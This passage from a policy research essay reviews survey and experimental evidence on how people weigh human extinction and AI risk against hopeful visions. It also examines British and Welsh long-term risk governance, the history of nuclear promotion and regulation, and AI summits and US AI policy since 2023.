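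None of this shows that a hopeful vision would increase support for a policy. Participants took the utopia as given, whereas a campaigner would have to persuade them that it was likely. They also didn't have to give anything up. Someone can think extinction would be uniquely bad and still oppose spending money to prevent it, because they think it won't happen or don't trust the government to do anything useful. Voters also needn't share Parfit's view to support many of the policies that reduce the risk. Vaccine factories, for example, would help in a pandemic that killed 80% of people as well as in one that could kill everyone. His view matters more for something like a remote refuge, which would save few lives in most disasters but might prevent extinction.

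People who work on existential risk tend to see extinction as uniquely bad. Of 28 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause and ranked the original outcomes as expected, 24 made this judgement without any prompting. Schubert and colleagues suggest that it may be a key motivation for such work. People could also adopt it after they join, and the survey can't establish which came first.

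### From high stakes to high priority

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely human extinction is this century. The median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, though with samples this small the difference could be due to chance. They also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. About 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk.

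These thresholds are very high. Even if only the eight billion people alive today count, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. How high a priority extinction risk should be also depends on how much of it governments could remove, but 92% of the American participants thought humanity could do something to reduce it.

The priority people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on whether the question mentions other issues. When Coleman and colleagues mentioned none, 63% of the Americans they surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When they asked another American sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. A campaign that relies on answers to the first kind of question will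 overestimate its support when budgets are tight.

The second sample also rated, from 1 to 7, who could meaningfully reduce the risk. Governments scored 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0. People evidently have much more confidence in society's ability to reduce the risk than in their own. The studies of utopian thinking found the same problem with visions of high-tech abundance.

Coleman and colleagues then ran two experiments to test whether they could change people's priorities. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants began by saying how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority. Thinking about the smaller disaster first made extinction look worse, and this group's median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group. But when participants divided limited resources between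 extinction and five current issues, on a scale from −3 to +3, the two groups hardly differed (0.54 and 0.64).

In the second experiment, half of 568 Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training lowered their median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5% but didn't change their thresholds or priorities. By their own standards, they had less reason than before to make prevention the top priority.

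Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. The first experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The share of people whose threshold was above their own estimate fell only from 75% to 63%, so about one person in eight gained a new reason to change their mind. If each of them had moved a full point towards extinction prevention, the average would have risen by about 0.12. The observed rise was 0.10, and an experiment of this size would usually miss an effect that small. The untreated groups also averaged +0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other on the same scale, which is hard to reconcile with fixed priorities.

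Neither experiment described a good future. Describing a utopia might change priorities where arithmetic did not, but its effect on a moral judgement is not enough reason to assume so.

### Concern about AI and support for rules

Many people are similarly concerned about AI but give it lower priority than other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, and only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity, but respondents ranked it below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, a chapter of a Pew Research Center report, reports that 57% of American adults rate AI's risks to society as high, far more than rate its benefits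 as high.

Many people are hopeful and worried at once. In a 2025 Pew survey of American workers that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 36% felt hopeful about the future use of AI at work and 33% felt overwhelmed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that Americans see both risks and benefits, much as they did in 2022. Worry is more common among women and people with lower household incomes, according to *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*.

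People who see more risk from AI generally want stricter rules. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. After controlling for politics, age, and trust in government, companies and AI itself, they found that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI down, and 0.59 in support for banning some advanced systems. This is only a correlation. Someone who already dislikes AI companies might agree with any statement against them, whether about danger or regulation.

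In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Participants chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, roughly 56% of the time against 44%. The preference was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, and weaker among people with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs. In China it was too small to be statistically significant.

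This is good evidence that the public does not want to give up safety for faster progress. But each proposal had to aim at either safety or faster progress, so participants could not express the belief that advocates of hopeful messages want them to hold, that safety rules are how we get the benefits.

In Germany, optimism about AI seems compatible with support for regulation. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people, about 90% of whom wanted legal requirements for AI. Whether people saw AI as a risk (42%), an opportunity (37%) or both (the rest) explained practically none of the variation in support for legal requirements in the researchers' statistical model. Even among people who thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements.

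Fear mattered more when people were asked how strict the rules should be. Among Germans who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the planned rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. This may explain why the American results differ, since Bullock and colleagues asked about slowdowns and bans, which involve much greater sacrifices than basic legal requirements. A hopeful public might accept those requirements but still resist a pause.

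### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and serious those outcomes were.

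The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people thought AI slightly more capable of causing those harms too. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which could be a sign of distraction. But that result was borderline after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

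People in every group remained more worried about immediate harms from AI than existential ones, so a few alarming headlines are unlikely to distract ordinary readers from present harms. The finding is weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which, unlike concern, are scarce.

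A claim about institutions would need evidence for each step. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and that the faster development made more people worry about extinction.

The experiments could also help test the opposite charge, that talk of benefits distracts from catastrophe, because one group read only about benefits. However, Hoes and Gilardi concentrate on the effects of the existential headlines, and the body of their article covers only beliefs about risk. They also asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible development, so someone could use their public data to check whether the hopeful headlines weakened support for either.

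### How well warnings about AI persuade

A longer and more personal warning may influence people more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Of the about 180 people there, 89 completed anonymous surveys both before and after the event that could be matched.

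Participants estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people (61%) didn't change their answer. The median rose further, from 50% to 70%, but participants chose from seven ranges, so this was a move of only one range. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, with little room to go higher.

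Newcomers to the subject changed their minds the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits the idea that a message has more effect on people who haven't settled their opinions. But there was no control group, and the audience, who had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, were much more worried than the general public from the start. Some may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, and nobody checked whether the change lasted even a week.

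Other evidence suggests that extinction is a poor theme for persuading the public. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 warnings on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The researchers attribute the poor result for existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and their lack of personal experience with anything like an AI takeover, though the test doesn't show which of these was responsible.

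This method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them increases support for regulation compared with no message. It also relies on people's judgment of what influences them, which may be as inaccurate as the public's predictions in the climate research. All 18 messages were about harm, so the test didn't measure how people respond to hopeful ones.

### Hopeful and fearful messages compared

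*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, comes closest to a direct comparison. In its experiment, 1,200 Americans read one of three articles or, in the control group, none. All three articles explained how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful one ended there, the hopeful one went on to describe promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

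All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, modeled on the one that approves medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. Those readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, which may explain their higher support. Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to have been the reason, since people who felt more fear supported regulation more. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, and people who felt more hope supported the pause less.

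The experiment therefore agrees fairly well with the climate research on efficacy. People are more willing to support a rule if they think it will work. But Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that because it used only one article for each tone, some other difference in the writing could explain the results. The study also used "hope" to mean confidence in safety measures, and none of the articles described a future worth reaching.

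Experiments on AI's benefits come closer to that, although most concern ordinary benefits in the near future. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans good news, bad news or no news about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, good news lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 4.2 points and bad news raised it by 5.4. Neither effect would quite pass the usual two-sided significance test. Good news raised support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling much more, by 15.4 points.

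In a May 2024 experiment, about 1,700 Americans read a mock news article on either AI's risks or its benefits, and another 1,330 read only a short definition of AI. The article on risks raised support for federal regulation by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits made no clear difference. These results suggest that promises of benefits mainly make people more enthusiastic about AI, and weaken support for regulation slightly if at all. That is mildly reassuring for advocates of hopeful messages, but it doesn't show that such messages help.

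Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, compared two one-sentence messages. One said that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and the other said that it could spell the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful message, 55% after the threatening one and 58% with neither. One sentence is too short to present a full vision, though, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so people's views may have been less settled then.

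Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment that compares how a full description of a good long-term future and a warning of catastrophe affect support for AI safety rules. The obvious design would give people the warning, the description, both or neither. Comparing people who got both with those who got only the warning would show whether hope adds anything to a warning. Comparing people who got only the description with those who got neither would show whether hope on its own weakens support.

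If the true effect were as small as the average for hopeful climate messages (d = 0.08), such an experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Four groups of that size would total 9,800 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. With about 300 per group, Johanna could reliably detect only effects about three times as large as d = 0.08, so the lack of a clear difference between the three articles doesn't mean they worked equally well.

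## How governments manage long-term risks and pursue long-term goals

Even with public support, officials still have to turn a policy into plans, budgets and rules. They can start from what might go wrong or from what people want. In risk management, they list hazards, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, make someone responsible for it, and decide how much risk to accept. When they pursue goals, they describe a better state of affairs, put money and staff into reaching it, and measure progress. Britain's National Risk Register is an example of risk management, and a Welsh law sets goals on behalf of future generations.

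### Britain's risk register

Since 2005, the British government has assessed the main risks to the country. The full assessment is secret, but the government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026), the latest edition covers 95 risks, including floods, terrorist attacks, power cuts and pandemics.

Each risk has a "lead government department", such as the health department for pandemics. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), this department estimates the risk's likelihood and impact, and panels of experts review the results. The estimates describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event. Officials score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and put its likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to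 over 25%. The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for attacks. For example, the scenario for a pandemic of an unknown disease, in which up to half the population has symptoms, scores 5 for impact and has a likelihood of 5–25%.

This method suits floods better than existential catastrophes. A reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely extremes, so it will rarely include human extinction. The impact scale also stops at 5, so a disaster that kills hundreds of thousands of people gets the same score as one that kills everyone. The short time horizon makes some dangers look negligible. A 2% chance of extinction over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.1% in any five years, which puts it in the lowest likelihood band.

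The UK government assesses "chronic" risks, which build up over many years, separately from sudden emergencies. Its first analysis of them, published in July 2025, covered 26 risks, including AI. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In the written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister Dan Jarvis did not promise to include them and pointed out that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk. But losing control of an AI system could also be a sudden emergency, and without a scenario in the register, councils and other departments have less information to plan with.

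The register doesn't oblige anyone to act. Government policy requires lead departments to plan for their risks, while the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 places legal duties to assess and prepare for risks mainly on local bodies, such as councils and the emergency services.

Covid-19 tested these arrangements. Since 2008, the register had ranked pandemic influenza as the top risk other than deliberate attacks. Yet the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) reports that when officials reviewed pandemic plans in February and March 2020, they judged that 82% could not meet the demands of a real incident. The Cabinet Office team that coordinated emergency planning had no power to formally check other departments' plans, and it had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for Britain leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers had never agreed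 how much pandemic risk they were willing to accept, so there was no agreed standard for judging whether the plans were good enough.

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, blames the risk assessment as well. Her *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) shows that the 2019 assessment put the worst case at 820,000 deaths for pandemic influenza and 200 for other new infectious diseases. Officials therefore had no scenario for a different virus that spread as widely as influenza, although outbreaks of two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had made such a virus foreseeable. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

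Officials had also thought too little about how to stop a pandemic. Their influenza scenario left out countermeasures because their effects were hard to predict, and they planned mainly to cope with mass illness. Hallett found that they had neglected the equipment, skills and staff needed for prevention, including those for a testing and contact tracing system that could expand quickly. This gives some support to the claim that stating a goal shows which protections people need, since anyone aiming to stop a pandemic would have had to ask how many people the country could test in a day.

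Katharine Hammond, who ran the coordinating team from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that her team lacked the capacity to work on several pandemic scenarios. She was probably right about the capacity, but a few more staff would have cost very little compared with the government's response to Covid-19, which the National Audit Office put at £370 billion by July 2021.

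The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole country and putting the Cabinet Office in charge. The UK Government (2025) kept lead departments because they have expertise and contacts, but made the Cabinet Office joint leader for these risks. It has also set up groups of outside experts to challenge its assumptions.

### Wales's goals for future generations

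The National Assembly for Wales, now called the Senedd, passed the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* to make public bodies think further ahead. The Act sets seven goals, including a healthier, a more equal and a more resilient Wales. Ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies must set objectives that "maximise" their contribution to each goal, and take "all reasonable steps" to meet those objectives. In doing so, they must consider long-term needs and how to prevent problems, involve the public, and seek to work with other bodies. Ministers must also set milestones with deadlines, report on progress every year, and publish a report on likely future trends after each election.

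Besides setting goals, the Act requires public bodies to try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. But it doesn't define how much harm would breach this limit. The Auditor General examines whether public bodies are working in the required way, and a Future Generations Commissioner can review them and make recommendations, but neither can overrule their decisions.

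Ten years later, Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that the Act had changed conversations and some decisions, but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Most public bodies had built their objectives into their main strategies, but they often hadn't worked out how to pay for them over the longer term, and tended to measure their own activities rather than the results. Objectives such as giving children "the best start in life" are hard to measure in any case.

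Several budgets shifted away from prevention. Between 2014–15 and 2022–23, spending on hospitals and other secondary care rose by 39% after inflation, while spending on primary care, which provides much of the preventive care, hardly changed. The auditors caution that health boards don't categorise primary care spending consistently. Councils cut their spending on community safety by 36% over roughly the same period.

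The body that pays for prevention often doesn't get the savings. Suppose a council could spend £1 million on preventing homelessness and save the public sector £3 million, of which £2.5 million would go to hospitals and the police. The council would lose £0.5 million, although the public sector as a whole would gain £2 million. Sharing a budget with the hospitals and the police would change the council's accounts, but a legal duty to consider the long term doesn't.

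The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) also found mixed results, and reported complaints about the Act's "lack of teeth". It asked the next Welsh government to consider letting the Commissioner challenge public bodies in court. Several witnesses said it was hard to prove that the Act had caused any particular decision. In the Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* (2025), half of the 20 assessments of progress towards national milestones showed an improvement since 2015, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the Act. The Act's defenders say that ministers always expected it to take 20 years, and that the pandemic and tight budgets hindered progress.

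In both systems, officials had named an important danger or goal, but nobody had the power to make them fund it adequately. The Welsh Act had been in force for about four years when Covid-19 arrived, yet Hallett concluded that emergency planning failed citizens in Wales and the rest of the United Kingdom. This is a weak test of the Act, since none of its goals mentions pandemics. But it suggests that a general duty to prevent problems isn't enough to produce a plan for a particular catastrophe.

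The United Nations' commitments to future generations are weaker still. In September 2024 its member states adopted the Pact for the Future, which includes a Declaration on Future Generations. They promised to consider the interests of people not yet born and agreed to review progress at the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The declaration isn't legally binding, and no auditor examines what governments do about it.

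### When good surprises count as risks

The main international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That effect can be better or worse than expected, so the definition covers existential hope as well as existential risk. Organisations that follow the standard have to know their objectives before they can identify their risks, and may decide to take more risk to pursue an opportunity.

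This definition matters in practice only if it changes what officials prepare for. Suppose a health department expects a new vaccine to take 300 days, but it could take between 100 and 600. If officials plan only for a delay, they may have no nurses or syringes ready when the vaccine arrives early, and people will die while it sits in a warehouse. Planning for an early arrival would cost little and save lives. Britain's register would not prompt officials to do this, because its impact scale measures only harm.

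Adding gains and losses into one score can also lead officials to accept a risk of catastrophe. A project with a 99% chance of earning £10 billion and a 1% chance of causing a £500 billion disaster has an expected value of £4.9 billion, so an official using a single score would approve it. Under a separate limit on catastrophic losses, the official would have to deal with the possible disaster first. Officials can therefore follow ISO 31000 in looking for good surprises, but they should record them separately and not let them offset a catastrophe.

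### Atoms for Peace

Governments have sometimes made the same agency responsible for both promoting and controlling a technology. A well-known case began on 8 December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the United Nations, four months after the Soviet Union had tested its first thermonuclear device. He first described the growth of the American arsenal and warned that no defence could guarantee a country's safety against nuclear attack. He then proposed a plan, later known as "Atoms for Peace", under which the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Material given to the agency could not go into bombs, and Eisenhower hoped that working together on a small scale would build trust where disarmament talks had failed.

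The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started work in 1957. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. To guard against military use, it relies on safeguards, under which governments keep accounts of their nuclear material and inspectors check them. The bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had proposed never became significant, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal directly with their partners.

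The IAEA's two tasks supported each other, because the promise of nuclear technology gave countries a reason to accept inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. Almost every country has joined. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason, since American allies such as West Germany and Japan also had American military protection. Still, it shows that a share in future gains can help persuade governments to accept restraint, as Drexler hopes.

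But promotion also spread the means of making bombs. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes but didn't have to accept international inspections of it. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from this reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion.

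Inspections also had limits. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting for years. IAEA members responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that sign it.

Political scientists disagree about how much civilian nuclear assistance contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly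 more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller argues that these programmes make it easier to build a bomb but also attract scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging.

These findings are partly compatible, because many countries received training or a research reactor but never built a power station. Neither study can show what would have happened without Atoms for Peace. Other suppliers might have sold the same technology with fewer conditions, or fewer countries might have learned to handle plutonium.

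### The Atomic Energy Commission

The conflict between promotion and control was sharper inside the United States. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme. In 1954 Congress told the commission to regulate the safety of nuclear power stations and to encourage private companies to build them. The commission therefore had to judge the safety of reactors that it wanted to succeed.

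In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. Safety advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote that there wasn't enough information to be sure it could run without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first refused to release the advisers' letter. Trade unions challenged the permit, but in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission, which still had to judge the reactor's safety before letting it operate. In 1966 some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't prove that the permit was a mistake, but withholding the letter made the decision hard to trust.

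In the early 1970s, tests also raised doubts about the emergency systems that are supposed to flood an overheating reactor with water. At public hearings, some of the commission's own experts said its safety rules were inadequate. By then many in Congress thought the commission could not judge an industry fairly while promoting it. The energy crisis added to the pressure for change, because the government wanted an agency to develop every source of energy. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons production to a separate agency.

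The split didn't remove the conflict at once. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. Critics have since made the opposite complaint, that a regulator blamed for accidents, but not for pollution from the coal plants that run instead, has little reason to approve anything. American companies had almost stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, although rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand were also important causes. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

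### How goals and limits can support each other

The IAEA and the Atomic Energy Commission both combined promotion with control, but their incentives differed. The IAEA could make assistance depend on inspections, so its promotional work gave it leverage. A strict safety decision by the commission, however, delayed the industry it was trying to create. This suggests that one agency can offer benefits and enforce limits if it makes the benefits conditional on the limits and its own success doesn't depend on approving as much as possible. India's nuclear test shows that a supplier has to set the conditions before it delivers a reactor, because it loses most of its leverage afterward.

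A separate regulator is safer when an agency's success depends on approvals. Governments accepted this principle in the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, which requires them to separate nuclear regulation from promotion. Japan signed it but kept its main safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the electricity company, and Japan created an independent regulator.

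A separate regulator can still take the goal into account. Ministers could set a target for clean electricity and a maximum acceptable risk of a serious accident, then leave the regulator to decide whether each reactor stays within the limit. If the regulator also had to publish how long its decisions took, people could see how much delay its caution caused. The British and Welsh experience suggests that the bodies responsible also need money for the work, and that somebody outside them needs the power to check it.

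The nuclear case doesn't show how often combined agencies fail, and American aviation is a counterexample. From 1958 to 1996, the Federal Aviation Administration had to encourage civil aviation as well as keep it safe, and flying became much safer. Congress removed the duty to promote only after a fatal crash in 1996 raised doubts about it. Crashes were frequent enough for officials to learn from them, and they frightened away passengers, so even a promoter had good reason to prevent them. An agency that promotes a technology capable of a rare catastrophe gets no such regular warnings. It could neglect safety for decades and still appear successful, which strengthens the case for a separate regulator.

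Nuclear energy is also unusual, so its lessons apply only partly to other technologies, including the AI systems that new government institutes now test. Nuclear bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can weigh. Anyone can copy software or a genetic sequence, so a supplier offering them in return for inspections would first need a way to keep control of them.

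## AI policy since 2023 and the place of opportunity in it

Since 2023, governments have begun to talk more about the benefits of AI. The first global AI summit was about safety, and 15 months later the American vice-president told another one that he had come to talk about opportunity. If such talk displaces protection, governments should have weakened their safeguards over the same period. But a safeguard needs somebody with a legal duty, a budget or staff to carry it out, and these didn't always change along with the speeches.

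### Four summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Yet the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and comes to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" three paragraphs later. The text mentions risks 18 times and opportunities three times. Here is how it compares with the later summits:

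| Summit | Main aim | Who signed | Testing | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safe development of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Some governments and companies agreed to work together on tests | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies | Governments would promote outside testing | Companies would set risk thresholds and stop if they couldn't stay below them |
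| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Nothing new | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing AI's benefits | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Voluntary tools and benchmarks | None |

The strongest commitments came from Seoul, where opportunity was already an official theme. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quoted Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that AI's potential would "only be unleashed if we're able to grip the risks". It also announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, would publish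 the level of risk they considered intolerable, and would "not develop or deploy" a model at all if they couldn't keep it below that level.

Many companies published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists policies from Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Samsung and a draft from xAI. The common elements METR found include conditions for halting development. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for ignoring them.

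Governments kept their Seoul commitments less well. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 countries and the EU planned to propose shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit. China attended the Seoul meeting but didn't sign. The Paris statement, which the Council of the European Union published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contained no thresholds, and its title suggests how far the agenda had moved towards inclusion and sustainability.

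Business Standard reported that the United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement. The American government objected to excessive regulation, while Britain, at least officially, wanted more about risk, since its spokesperson complained that the statement didn't go far enough into the harder questions of national security.

By the New Delhi summit, the declarations had almost stopped mentioning danger. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety", though its passage on secure and trustworthy AI supports "industry-led voluntary measures". Companies made separate promises, the first about sharing data on how people use AI (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026).

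The language and the commitments weakened together after Seoul, but the summits also grew. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and a text that all four can accept will probably be vague whatever its theme. The hosts also had different aims. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the boost from the Indian summit at $200 billion. A host trying to attract AI companies has an obvious reason to avoid negotiating limits on them at the summit.

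### Vance's speech and the American plan

In a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, JD Vance, the American vice-president, contrasted AI safety, the subject of the earlier conference, with his own subject, "AI opportunity" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that restrictions would unfairly help established companies. The line people remember is that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

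Supporters welcomed this as a break with the past. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, described the tone of earlier summits as "pessimistic and foreboding". That description is hard to reconcile with the first sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, or with most of what ministers said in Seoul.

The main shift from safety to opportunity in American policy came before the Paris speech, though the speech is often treated as the turning point. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and three weeks before the speech. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation.

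In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which proposed over 90 actions. Most were meant to promote growth, for example by speeding up permits for data centres. The plan also called for officials to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, and to avoid funding states whose rules were too burdensome.

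But the plan was more protective than the speech. It assigned the renamed centre to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It proposed research into how models work internally and how to control them. It also called for federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, which would make it harder to build a dangerous virus.

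These were proposals, though, and officials missed the deadline for a related task. In May 2025 Trump had given them 90 days to revise the existing rules on DNA screening. Overall, the United States lost a legal duty on AI developers in 2025 and kept a testing body under a new name. Losing the duty did weaken protection, but the speech didn't cause that loss.

### Britain's plan and its renamed institute

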